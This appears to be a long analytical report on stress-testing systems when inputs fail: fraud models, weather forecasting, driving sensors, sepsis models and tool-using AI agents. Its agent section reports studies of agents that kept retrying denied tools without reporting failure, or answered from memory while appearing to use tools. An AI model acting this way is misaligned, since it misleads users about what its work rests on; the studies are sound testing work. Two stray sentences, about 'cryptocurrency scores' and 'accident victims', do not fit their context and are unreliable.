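Detection delay is the most important measure for a silent failure, and the team should record both when an alarm went off and when a person acted on it. In the 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy analyzed, crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect and silent failures 4.2 days. The true average for silent failures is probably longer, because the data include only failures that someone noticed. A short test can't measure delays of several days. If no one notices a simulated outage in six hours, the team knows only that the detection delay is more than six hours and has to estimate the rest.

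The team should sort wrong decisions by severity, since ten missed frauds of $20 matter less than one of $5,000. It should list the alarms that went off and those that should have. It should also measure how long the fallback took to start and find out what happened to payments in the meantime.

The backlog after the feed returns can last longer than the outage. Suppose the payment company's reviewers can check 60 payments an hour and normally receive 50. During a six-hour outage they receive 90 an hour, so 180 payments pile up. Once the feed is back, they can clear only 10 of these an hour, so catching up takes 18 hours. A team that stopped measuring when the feed returned would miss those 18 hours, which are three-quarters of the disruption.

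Totals can hide a complete failure in a small group. Basiri and colleagues give the example of a television brand that few customers own. All of those customers could be unable to watch anything, and the total number of video starts might not visibly change. Including more of them in the test would reveal the problem but also expose more of them to it, which Netflix has been reluctant to do. The payment company could avoid this dilemma by using recorded data to test the loss of one brand of phone.

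Paul and Nandy also compared defenses by counting how many components each fault reached. Circuit breakers cut the average from 3.8 components to 0.4, and automatic checks on output quality caught 73% of silent failures that would otherwise have reached users. They used one test system and designed the faults themselves, so the results may not hold elsewhere. A team can run the same comparison on its own system before paying for a new defense.

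### Safeguards

Any live test needs an abort switch that ends the fault immediately. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on chaos engineering, describes experiments that were supposed to affect a small percentage of users but affected more, so engineers had to stop them. Netflix's system stops a test automatically if it detects too much harm to customers. Its usual monitoring data are about five minutes old, so the engineers built a faster count to trigger the stop. They also had to raise the error limit substantially, because a single faulty device can report the same error repeatedly and cause a false stop.

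The team should try the switch before injecting anything and make sure it doesn't depend on the part about to fail. In Google's earthquake drill, staff needed to redirect alerts to offices elsewhere, but the outage also affected the system for doing so.

Netflix limits the number of people affected by capping all the experiments running at one time at a combined 5% of traffic in any region. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are available, and never while the company is moving traffic away from a region in trouble. These rules are sensible, but they mean the tests can't show how the company would cope with an outage at night or on a weekend.

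Labels keep test records separate from real ones. Uber's system injects faults only into requests labeled as tests, so ordinary riders are unaffected. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes a simpler label. A Microsoft team tested its security monitoring by creating a fake account called "eviluser" and checking whether it topped the list of alerts. The paper also reports that finding a red team's activity in the logs takes a very long time, even if the team took careful notes, because a note may give only the name of a tool and a time. The payment company should therefore label each affected payment automatically. Engineers can then also exclude those payments from the data they use to retrain the model.

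Finally, people who depend on the system's output need advance notice of the test. At the payment company, these might include the shops' support staff and the finance department, who could otherwise mistake a rise in declined payments for a real problem. If the drill is unannounced, telling one contact in each group is enough.

Google requires a technical review of every test and a plan for undoing it. During the drills, a command center monitors all the tests and can reverse them. Services that would certainly fail a test are exempt, because there is no point in causing an outage to confirm a known weakness. Even with these precautions, Google's drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue.

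### Are simulated outages too tidy?

Real outages are messier than simulated ones, which usually start at a planned moment, affect one thing and end on schedule. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024), which covers 160 papers and software projects, found discrepancies between the faults that existing tools can simulate and the failures that occur in practice. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) criticizes tests that delete values evenly at random, because real gaps are mostly systematic. For example, a faulty app update might remove device data only for one brand's customers.

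Netflix engineers tested what would happen if a certain service returned errors, and the rest of the system coped well. Later, all of the service's servers disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them. The test had not covered this failure because the tool could simulate only errors at the time.

Testers can best answer this objection by replaying past incidents with their real timing. Injecting one bad file and leaving it there would have reproduced the crash in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, but not the on-and-off pattern that misled its staff. Replaying the original sequence of good and bad files would test the company's repairs better.

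The payment company can do the same with its supplier's last outage. If answers slowed down for 20 minutes, stopped for five, returned for ten and then stopped for three hours, the stand-in program can follow that schedule exactly. Replay doesn't fully answer the objection, because it covers only past failures that somebody recorded in enough detail. The team still has to invent scenarios for the rest.

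### Evidence that the tests find real faults

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 failures chosen at random from severe problems that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data. In 48 of them, all or most users lost access or data. Of these catastrophic failures, 92% happened because the software mishandled a non-fatal error that it had detected.

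Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or only logged it, shut down far more than necessary, or contained a note such as "TODO" where a programmer had not finished it. One unfinished handler contributed to a failure on 4,000 machines, and an administrator had to log in to each one separately. In another 23%, the code was so wrong that running it once in a test would have exposed the fault. Simple tests could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

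A feed outage makes a system run this kind of code, which may otherwise go unused for years. The study also supports the cheaper test settings. Three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures, so a test copy can be small. In 84% of the failures, the logs contained every event that had triggered the problem, which would help anyone trying to replay a past incident.

However, the 58% is a judgment made in hindsight. The developers had already tested these programs thoroughly, in some cases by injecting random errors, and the study covers the failures that testing missed. Most (77%) required more than one event, and the order of events usually mattered. A tester who only cuts the device feed during normal operation might never find a fault that appears when the feed fails just after a restart.

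Uber's results are more recent and come from running tests rather than studying past failures. Since early 2024, more than 180,000 automated tests have found 23 weaknesses that other methods had missed. Twelve were serious enough to stop people from ordering rides or food. In about 70% of the weaknesses, a supposedly unimportant service disrupted an essential function. The median time to fix a weakness was 64 days.

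Both sets of evidence are stronger for obvious failures than for silent ones. Only one of the 48 catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied showed up as an incorrect result, and Uber's tests mainly check whether a customer can complete a task. A payment model that approved every fraudulent payment would pass such a test unless the team also checked the model's decisions.

Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the error-handling code and working backward to a test that reaches it, instead of injecting errors at random. An engineer at the payment company could list every place where the software handles a late, missing or invalid response from the device supplier, then make the stand-in program reproduce each case.

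## What have experiments with withheld inputs found?

Weather forecasters have tested what happens when inputs are lost for decades, largely to learn which instruments are worth paying for. They replay recorded data with one source left out, as the payment company could do with last year's payments. Researchers have run similar tests on self-driving cars. There is much less evidence from medicine.

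### Rerunning the weather without one source

A weather forecast begins with an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Forecasting centers produce it through *data assimilation*, which uses the latest observations to correct a short forecast made a few hours earlier. In an *observing-system experiment*, researchers run the assimilation and forecasts for a past period twice, once with every observation and once with one source withheld. They compare both sets of forecasts with the actual weather.

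They often express the result as a percentage change in error:

change = 100 × (*E*₁ − *E*₀) / *E*₀

*E*₀ is the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) with all the data, and *E*₁ is the same error without the withheld source. If the error in forecasts of tomorrow's temperature rises from 1.00 to 1.05 degrees, the change is 5%. Very different outcomes can produce that figure. If every forecast was off by 1 degree before, every forecast could now be off by 1.05 degrees, or 99 in 100 could still be off by 1 degree and one by 3.35 degrees.

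The experiments have to be long, because the short forecast that starts each cycle still carries information from earlier observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran its tests over two seasons, eight months in total. According to *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system*, two of the five kinds of data had the most effect on the main accuracy scores: conventional observations, such as those from weather balloons and ground stations, and satellite measurements of microwave radiation. Infrared instruments made the system more robust.

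Aircraft data matter too, especially for hurricanes. Crews fly into storms and drop instrument packages called dropsondes. *America Needs Fully-Funded Hurricane Forecasting* (Tang, 2026) cites a study in which computer forecasts of hurricane tracks were up to 24% more accurate with dropsonde data than without. The typical gain was presumably smaller.

Forecasters faced an actual loss of data from March to May 2020, when lockdowns eliminated 50–75% of the weather observations that aircraft report in flight. Chen (2020), in *COVID‐19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast*, found that forecasts of surface weather became much worse over regions with busy air traffic, including North America and southeast China. Forecasts for western Europe worsened less, which Chen attributes to the region's dense network of other observations.

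This was a live outage, but it had no control run. Chen compared spring 2020 with the springs of 2017 to 2019, and some springs are harder to predict than others. Forecasts also got substantially worse over remote regions. Errors could have spread there from places that had lost their aircraft data, or something else could have made that spring hard to predict. An observing-system experiment avoids this problem because both runs forecast the same weather.

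### The dispute over military satellites

Microwave sensors are valuable for observing hurricanes because they can detect a storm's structure beneath the cloud tops. Some of the best are on three US Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) satellites, which were launched in 2003, 2006 and 2009 and expected to last five years. A Navy center processes their data and passes them to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is responsible for US hurricane forecasts.

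NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) notified users in June that the Navy center would permanently stop supplying the data by June 30. The satellites still worked. According to Scientific American's *Hurricane Forecasters Keep Crucial Satellite Data Online after Threatened Cuts*, the problem was that the processing system on the ground ran on an operating system too old to update, which raised cybersecurity concerns.

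Hurricane specialists objected. Michael Lowry, formerly of NOAA's hurricane center, estimated that the program provided about half of the microwave scans available to forecasters. In Stars and Stripes (2025), he warned that losing them would greatly increase the odds of missing a storm's rapid intensification or misjudging its position. A satellite can scan a storm only when it passes overhead, so losing the program would mean longer waits between scans. If forecasters usually got a scan every 6 hours, they would get one every 12. A rapidly intensifying hurricane can gain 35 miles per hour of wind speed in a day.

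NOAA replied that DMSP was "a single dataset in a robust suite" of tools that included other satellites, aircraft, buoys, balloons and radar. It said the microwave sounder on its own satellites provides the richest and most accurate satellite observations available. But E&E News' *Trump terminates satellite data considered crucial to storm forecasting* reports that NOAA's microwave sensors have lower resolution and tend to be less useful for detailed hurricane forecasts. The aircraft typically fly only into Atlantic hurricanes that forecasters expect to reach land, and they rarely fly in the Pacific.

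Both sides could be right, because a sensor can be excellent for a global model's average score and still be too coarse to show the eye of a hurricane. Lowry's 50% refers to scans and NOAA's list covers instruments, so neither measures how much worse a forecast would be. An observing-system experiment could estimate that for a computer model, but it would miss the effect on forecasters who look at the scans directly to judge whether a storm is strengthening.

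The Navy first postponed the shutdown to July 31. It later moved the end date to the fall of 2026, according to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025). NOAA warned users in *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data Distribution Extended Beyond July 31, 2025* (2025) that support would be "best effort," eight hours a day, five days a week.

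Congress then settled the matter in the annual defense act, which the president signed on December 18, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The act requires the Space Force to operate the satellites for as long as possible. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF to Operate Legacy Weather Sats Until at Least 2028*, a spokesperson says the satellites will run until they stop working, which the service expects no earlier than 2028. NOAA also gained a second source when it finalized an agreement on July 16, 2026 to receive data from the first replacement satellite, according to its *Operational Release of Weather System Follow-on Microwave Program (WSF-M01) Satellite Data* (2026).

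The law keeps the satellites flying, but it doesn't prevent outages in their data feed. NOAA's *DMSP F-17 SSMI/S Outage* (2026) reports a gap of more than four days in March 2026. June had two more gaps within two weeks, one of 32 hours, reported in NOAA's *SSMI/S data* (2026), and one of more than four days, reported in NOAA's *DMSP SSMI/S data* (2026). The three gaps total almost ten days.

The March outage began with one satellite. The feed came back briefly and failed again, and the other two satellites then had outages as well. Data from all three pass through the same ground center, so they provide less redundancy than their number suggests. One of the two long outages began on a Saturday and the other on a federal holiday. Three cases are too few to show that weekday-only support was to blame, but a red team testing this feed should include a long weekend.

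### AI weather models

A missing feed affects many AI weather models only indirectly. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecasts from an analysis that the center's physics-based system, IFS, has already prepared. *OSEs with IFS and AIFS* withheld four kinds of data in turn (conventional observations, microwave, infrared and measurements based on GPS signals) and gave both models the same analyses. Both models' forecasts got significantly worse.

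In that experiment, the assimilation system filled the gaps left by the outage, so AIFS received a complete but somewhat less accurate map of the atmosphere, with no blanks or zeros. The result therefore shows how a less accurate starting point affects the forecast, but not how an AI model would handle missing values in its input.

Other AI models take in observations directly, so they have to handle missing observations themselves. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) says that these models generally still perform significantly worse than conventional operational systems, although its own regional model, ObsCast, reaches state-of-the-art accuracy for short-term forecasts.

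Experiments on two versions of one direct model, FuXi Weather, show how such tests can be misread. For *FuXi Weather* (2024), researchers removed satellite instruments one at a time. Removing one humidity sensor made almost no difference, which they attributed to its low resolution and few channels. Removing others made the analysis worse, and the errors spread from one variable to another in the resulting forecasts.

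In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), removing an instrument usually increased the error, but removing each of three types of data improved some variables. This was probably because these data were often missing from the training records, so the model had never properly learned to use them. When the researchers filled the historical gaps with simulated observations and retrained the model, the same data looked very important, but their importance was exaggerated because the simulated observations lacked realistic errors.

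A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean that a model works well without an input, or that it never made good use of the input. A team can tell which by comparing the model with one trained without the input. If the two models are equally accurate when the feed is working, the input was not improving the first model's accuracy.

Models lose the least accuracy in tests that remove data in scattered pieces. *OMG-HD* (2024) hid 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of weather-station reports from a model covering the United States. Accuracy declined only slightly, and at most forecast lengths the model still beat the conventional US system it was compared with. But as with the scattered missing pixels, neighboring data can fill such gaps. The test doesn't cover the loss of every report, which could happen if the network that collects them failed.

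*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) estimated how much each observation helped reduce the forecast error of another ECMWF model. The model relied mainly on balloon measurements where it had them and on satellites in remote places. Estimating contributions this way takes less computation than withholding each source in turn, but it measures the effect of small changes around normal operation. Like the feature-importance scores for the payment model, these estimates could be badly wrong about the effect of losing a source entirely.

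A forecast that gets worse does less damage if the system also reports that it is less certain. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests this on a model that separates uncertainty due to the observations from uncertainty due to the model itself. The researchers withhold one stream of observations on 24 start dates and produce 49 forecasts for each date. If the separation works, the uncertainty due to the observations should rise and the uncertainty due to the model should stay the same. They use the same random numbers with and without the stream so that chance doesn't obscure the comparison. A red team could use the same design to test any model that reports its confidence.

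The models also differ from one another more than their similar accuracy might suggest. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI models perfect values for one variable, such as wind, partway through a 60-day forecast, the reverse of a withholding test. In two of them, the correction improved other variables in a physically sensible way, even in the tropics. Overall, the four behaved very differently, so a result for one AI model is weak evidence about another.

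### Cars without cameras or lidar

A self-driving car's *perception model* turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects and their positions. Many cars combine cameras, which are good for identifying objects, with *lidar*, which measures distance using laser pulses. Researchers test the loss of either sensor by deleting its data from recorded drives in which people have already labeled every object.

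The main score is *mean average precision* (mAP). It measures how well a model finds objects of each class, such as cars or pedestrians, while avoiding false detections, and averages the results over the classes. The widely used nuScenes benchmark also has a combined score, NDS. Half of NDS is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the model estimates the position, size, speed and other properties of the objects it finds.

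*MambaFusion* (2026) reports both scores for a recent model when it loses all its cameras or all its lidar. The figures below are percentages of the model's score with every sensor working.

| Sensors working | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 100% | 100% |
| Lidar only | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| Cameras only | 67.3% | 79.7% |

Removing lidar lowers the model's mean average precision (mAP) by about a third, more than twice the drop from removing the cameras. Both drops look smaller in the nuScenes detection score (NDS), because half of that score measures errors such as wrong position or speed, and only for objects the model detects. A missed pedestrian therefore lowers mAP but doesn't affect that half of NDS.

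The detection scores in *MambaFusion* don't establish its conclusion that the system keeps "essential safety margins" without a sensor. A safety margin depends on which objects the model misses, how close they are and whether the car can still stop, and a detection score measures none of these.

The researchers had trained the model for such failures by randomly removing whole sensors with a probability of 0.15, a technique called *modality dropout*. It probably helps, since *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that standard ways of combining cameras and lidar deteriorate substantially when one is missing. But the percentages in the table compare the model with itself, so they can't show how much the dropout helped, or how much it hurt performance when every sensor worked. To measure both, a team would have to train the same model with and without dropout and test each version with all its sensors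 and with each one missing. Random deletion did make the cryptocurrency scores worse when the data were complete.

Lidar also mattered more than cameras in other benchmarks. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that clean lidar data made up for blocked cameras, but detection dropped significantly without lidar. In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), a model had an mAP of 68.3% without its front camera and 65.9% with only its front camera. nuScenes cars carry six cameras, so losing five lowered mAP by only 2.4 points more than losing one.

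That comparison also shows a weakness in the score, which counts objects behind the car the same as objects ahead, even though a car on a highway is far more likely to hit something in front of it. A team testing the loss of the front camera should report results for objects in the car's path separately.

Partial losses raise the same issue. *DepthFusion* (2025) removed every lidar point more than 40 meters away, and its model's mAP fell only from 33.6% to 31.2%. The first figure already reflects sparse or missing points at that distance, so it isn't a score for normal conditions. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 40 meters in a second and a half, so a model that finds distant objects late leaves little time to react.

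### Patients without fresh measurements

Hospitals use risk models to warn staff that a patient may be developing *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These models use vital signs, such as heart rate, and laboratory results. Patients don't have every test every hour, so most of the inputs are missing even when the data feeds are working.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a model for which 79% of the input values were missing. The software fills the gaps by repeating the last known vital sign for up to 4 hours and the last known laboratory result for up to 24 hours. This reduced the missing share to 22%. The researchers chose these limits because at least three-quarters of patients had a new reading within that time.

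The model, scored hour by hour on test data, recognized 85.4% of the hours with sepsis and correctly gave no warning in 96.8% of the others. Its overall accuracy of 95.6% implies that about one hour in ten involved sepsis. At that rate, in 1,000 hours of patient data, the model would miss about 15 of the 100 hours with sepsis and give false warnings in about 29 of the other 900.

Those figures describe ordinary gaps in the data. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* also built its model on records with up to 80% of the data missing or wrong, from a database of 40,336 intensive-care patients. Neither study cut off a feed, so neither measures how many more missed cases or false alarms a laboratory system outage would cause. For a hospital, this is the largest gap in the evidence from the three fields.

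A model trained on incomplete records still needs that test, because an outage changes which values are missing. Doctors normally order more tests for patients who worry them, but an outage stops results for every patient.

The hold limits also determine how long a test has to be. If the laboratory feed failed at midnight, SepsisAI's rule would keep supplying the previous day's results, which would expire one by one until the following midnight. If a patient's kidneys began to fail at 3 a.m., the model could still be receiving normal kidney results at noon. An alarm that counted missing values would not go off during the most dangerous hours, because the old results would fill the gaps. A two-hour test would find nothing wrong. A useful test would replay at least 25 hours of records without laboratory results, and at least 5 hours without vital signs, to cover both the stale values and the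 blanks that follow.

A hospital could run this replay on its own past patients, because it knows which of them developed sepsis. It should score the model by patient as well as by hour. If a patient has sepsis for 48 hours and the model recognizes it 6 hours late, the model is right for 87.5% of those hours, but the patient could die because of the delay.

### How the three fields compare

The fields differ most in how quickly losing an input takes effect. In weather forecasting the effect is gradual, because assimilation carries over information from each analysis to the next. A car that loses its lidar has to operate without it from the next moment. A sepsis model that reuses old values falls in between, because it appears to work normally for hours before its inputs disappear. The payment model keeps no earlier data unless the software caches device data, so it is closer to the car.

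Redundancy helped when another source measured much the same thing in the same place. Western Europe had other observations to replace the missing aircraft data, and lidar largely made up for missing cameras. Cameras replaced lidar less well, because they have to infer the distances that lidar measures. A second source also has to fail separately from the first, and the three military satellites did not because they shared a ground system. In medicine, yesterday's blood test is a poor substitute for today's when the patient's condition is changing.

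In all three fields, average scores can hide the errors that matter most. One hurricane that strengthens overnight has little effect on a global weather score, and one pedestrian has little effect on mAP. Among the accident victims, the method that did better overall did worse for one group of 15. For weather and driving, the way the scores are calculated makes this risk clear, but we can't tell from the averages how often severe errors occurred.

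Offline results are most reliable for deciding which inputs matter. For example, the finding that microwave data rank near the top comes from months of real observations. The size of a loss in such a test does not reliably predict the harm from a real outage. A weather center that permanently lost a source could retune its system and send more aircraft, which would reduce the damage. A car that detects the loss of its lidar can slow down. But a live failure could also be worse than the test suggests, because a replay leaves out timeouts, stale caches and slow human reactions.

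The best way to check an offline result is against a past outage. NOAA's notices give the start and end of each 2026 outage to the minute, so a team that runs a model on those data could withhold the same feed offline for the same days and compare the resulting forecasts with those the live system issued.

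## How do AI agents cope when their tools fail?

Suppose the payment company also uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An *agent* is a language model that works toward a goal in steps, using outside software. This one can look up a payment, read the shop's refund policy and issue a refund. A programmer chose in advance the substitute value that the fraud model receives when the device feed fails. But when the payment lookup fails, the agent typically receives an error message, and often nobody has decided what it should do next.

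### How an agent gets its data

A language model reads and writes text. To look up a payment, it writes a *tool call*, which names a program and gives its inputs, such as the payment number. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes either another tool call or an answer. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to an agent and exchanging requests and results.

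When a tool call fails, the model receives the failure only as more text in its input. The agent may repeat the call, change its inputs, switch to another tool, ask the user, or stop and report the problem. It may also invent a missing value, such as a payment amount, and continue.

The right response depends on the failure. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, give three examples. If a service is temporarily unavailable, retrying may work. If the call left out a required value, the agent has to supply it. If the agent lacks permission, retrying won't help, and it should tell the user. Agents often choose badly even in the easiest case. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call at most 37% of the time.

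### Errors the agent can see

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight or ordering a product with a coupon. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. In half of the main runs, 15–20% of tool calls went wrong. Some timed out, some hit a *rate limit* (a refusal because of too many requests), and others returned incomplete, stale or differently formatted data.

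The reported success rate was about 97% under ideal conditions and 84% when tool faults coincided with reworded and cluttered requests. Faults lowered success by 7.5% for a simple agent design called ReAct and by 10% for Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gupta also tested some faults separately and concluded that rate limits do the most harm. But each test had only 80 runs. The agents succeeded in 75 runs with rate limits and 79 with timeouts, so the ranking depends on a difference of four runs.

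A later experiment, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), found much larger losses. The researchers based their faults on problems that people had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads, mostly bug reports and proposed fixes, from 1,774 public collections of MCP tools. A language model sorted the threads by type of failure and by whether the failure was permanent, temporary or intermittent. The researchers kept 13,824 threads after discarding those that were unclear or described no failure. Of these, 9,075 described a permanent error message, so their software chose that fault with a probability of about 66%. Wrong or garbled results made up 19% of the mix, and slow or missing replies made up 10%.

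This method gives realistic types of failure but probably too many permanent ones (91% of the mix), because people are less likely to file a bug report about a fault that disappears after a minute. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix as a stress test and do not use it to estimate how often tools fail.

One study tested two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks using three agent frameworks. Another language model scored the results. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them, but the agents still finished 88–97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework. Because they usually gave an answer, even if it was much worse, an alarm that counted unfinished tasks would have missed most of the drop in quality.

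The two experiments differ mainly in how long the faults lasted. In Gupta's, fewer than one call in five went wrong, and a retry could often succeed. In the MCP experiment, the software usually introduced a permanent fault at the first tool call, which then affected every later call to any tool. Gupta's results are closer to the effects of an unreliable connection, while the MCP results are closer to those of an outage that lasts for the whole task.

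Brief errors are normal in an agent's work. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, found at least one tool error in 94.2% of successful runs by the coding agent Claude Code and in 80.7% of unsuccessful ones. A red team would therefore learn little from counting errors about whether the agent could do its job.

### A failed run, step by step

One of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues describe used gpt-oss-120B for a task that required a car-price service.

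1. The agent called one of the service's three tools and received an "access denied" error.
2. It tried again with slightly different inputs. Before long, all three tools had denied it access.
3. Its written reasoning noted that this might be a permission problem and that it could stop.
4. It kept calling the tools until it ran out of steps.
5. The run ended without an answer, or even a message that the service was unavailable.

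The agent had considered the right response at step 3 but did not act on it. In the reasoning Iannillo and colleagues examined from another framework, the model never clearly distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one, and typically treated its own inputs as the cause and adjusted them. Across all runs, agents switched tools after 57% of failed calls, retried the same tool after 21%, and stopped using tools after 22%.

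Stopping at step 3 would have served the user better but might not have raised the score. In another run, an agent reported that it could not use a map-search tool, offered to try a different approach, and scored zero on every measure. An agent that could not look up upcoming AI conferences answered from memory and scored 9.4 out of 10, even though conference details go out of date.

Iannillo and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving credit only to runs that scored at least 2 for appropriate tool use. But the conference run scored 9.8, so it would still have received full credit. A red team should trace each important fact in an answer back to a tool result. For the refund agent, that means checking that the refund amount came from the payment record.

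### Wrong answers that look normal

A tool can also return a wrong value without reporting an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared these silent faults with reported errors on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files and trading shares. The six models came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, all of which now have successors. In each run with a fault, one call timed out, named a missing tool, failed because an input had apparently been renamed, or returned a wrong value, such as a number 20–60% too high or too low.

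Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an error message and 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. Kraishan judged this from what the agents wrote, so an agent that responded to a wrong value without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

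The wrong values barely changed what the agents did to the files and accounts. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Timeouts also had little effect, at 59.6%, but a missing tool lowered the figure to 39.9%. The wrong values did so little partly because agents often only read a value and passed it on to the user. If the refund agent reads the wrong delivery date, the customer will get a wrong answer, but a tester who checks only the database would miss the error because the database will still be correct.

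In *When Tools Fail* (2026), Zhu, Ma and colleagues found that wrong values did far more damage. They built ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools, and tested nine models on it. Each fault produced either an error message or a corrupted result, and affected either the first call to a tool (temporary) or every call to it (permanent). They repeated the tests with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures and suggested how to respond. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed.

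| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | Not tested | 71% | Not tested |
| Temporary error message | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Permanent error message | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Temporary corrupted result | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Permanent corrupted result | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

The corrupted results were often absurd, such as a negative price or yen as the currency of Beijing, because the test used only errors that common sense could detect. Without the warning, both models still failed more than 90% of these tasks. Newer models have replaced these two and GPT-5.5, which was also tested.

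ToolMaze and Kraishan's experiment differ on how much harm wrong values cause, partly because they define success differently. ToolMaze corrupted values that later steps depended on, and to pass, an agent generally had to retry, find another route or stop. In Kraishan's tasks, an agent could accept a wrong value and still leave every file and account as it should be.

Real tools can return misleading results even when nothing is down. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, traced many failures to services that exposed only part of the underlying data. A red team can imitate this by having a tool return only the first page of a customer's payments and checking whether the agent requests the rest.

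### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger of their two models was more resilient. Under faults, it kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the estimate was very imprecise. The larger model's share could have been anywhere from 39 percentage points lower to 37 points higher. The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though about half of that gap existed without faults.

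ToolMaze did find that larger models recovered from faults more often, but only slightly. Among its six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success without faults, but only 5 points in recovery from faults. At that rate, a model with 120 billion parameters would recover about 4 percentage points more often than one with 20 billion. The MCP experiment was far too imprecise to detect such a difference, so the two findings are compatible. Neither is strong evidence about the effect of size, since the ToolMaze models also differed in developer and training.

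Extra reasoning didn't clearly help either. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with versions from the same families that don't. The reasoning models were 10 percentage points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but 9 points less likely to notice the fault. Both groups recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results don't support assuming that paying for more reasoning will make a company's agent safer in an outage.

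### Did the action take place?

So far the agent has mostly been trying to get information. Suppose instead that it asks the payment service to refund $80, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The agent doesn't know whether the refund went through.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) analyze uncertainty about whether an action took effect, in a catalog of eight ways that actions can go wrong. When an agent can't tell whether an $80 refund went through, repeating it may give the customer $160, and assuming it worked may leave the customer with nothing. Reversing the refund as a precaution could take $80 from a customer who never received it.

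The catalog also includes problems that occur when every tool works correctly. In one example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, putting the agent €100 over budget. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Testing each booking tool separately would not reveal this problem.

One protection against repeated actions is *idempotency*, which means that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent, but sending an $80 refund isn't if a second request sends another $80. A payment service can make refunds idempotent by requiring a unique key for each refund. If it receives the same key again, it doesn't send the money again.

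Idempotency makes it safe to retry a refund, but the agent also needs to know whether the first attempt worked. The service can make this clear by returning the original result when it receives the same key, or by letting the agent look up the refund's status. If the service does neither, or is still down, the agent can't tell the customer whether the refund went through.

MCP does little to help with this. A tool can be labelled idempotent, but the label is only a hint and doesn't provide an idempotency key or a way to check an action's status. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 publicly listed tools and found that 26% had no such labels. The share was 47% when they excluded one publisher that supplied almost half of the tools. A newer, experimental MCP feature lets an agent check on a long-running task, but the agent can also lose the reply containing the task's identifier.

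*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested what happens when software crashes or loses a reply during an action. Xu replayed 96 recorded responses in which two models proposed actions such as updating a support ticket, with 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. No model ran during the trials, so the results concern the software that carries out an agent's actions and would not change much with a newer model.

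A separate log recorded what had actually happened to the tickets and other records. The results were the same on both operating systems.

| Software around the model | Trials with a repeated action | Unclear outcomes after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting record of actions, no keys | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Record of actions and idempotency keys | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Record, keys and a check of the actual state | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

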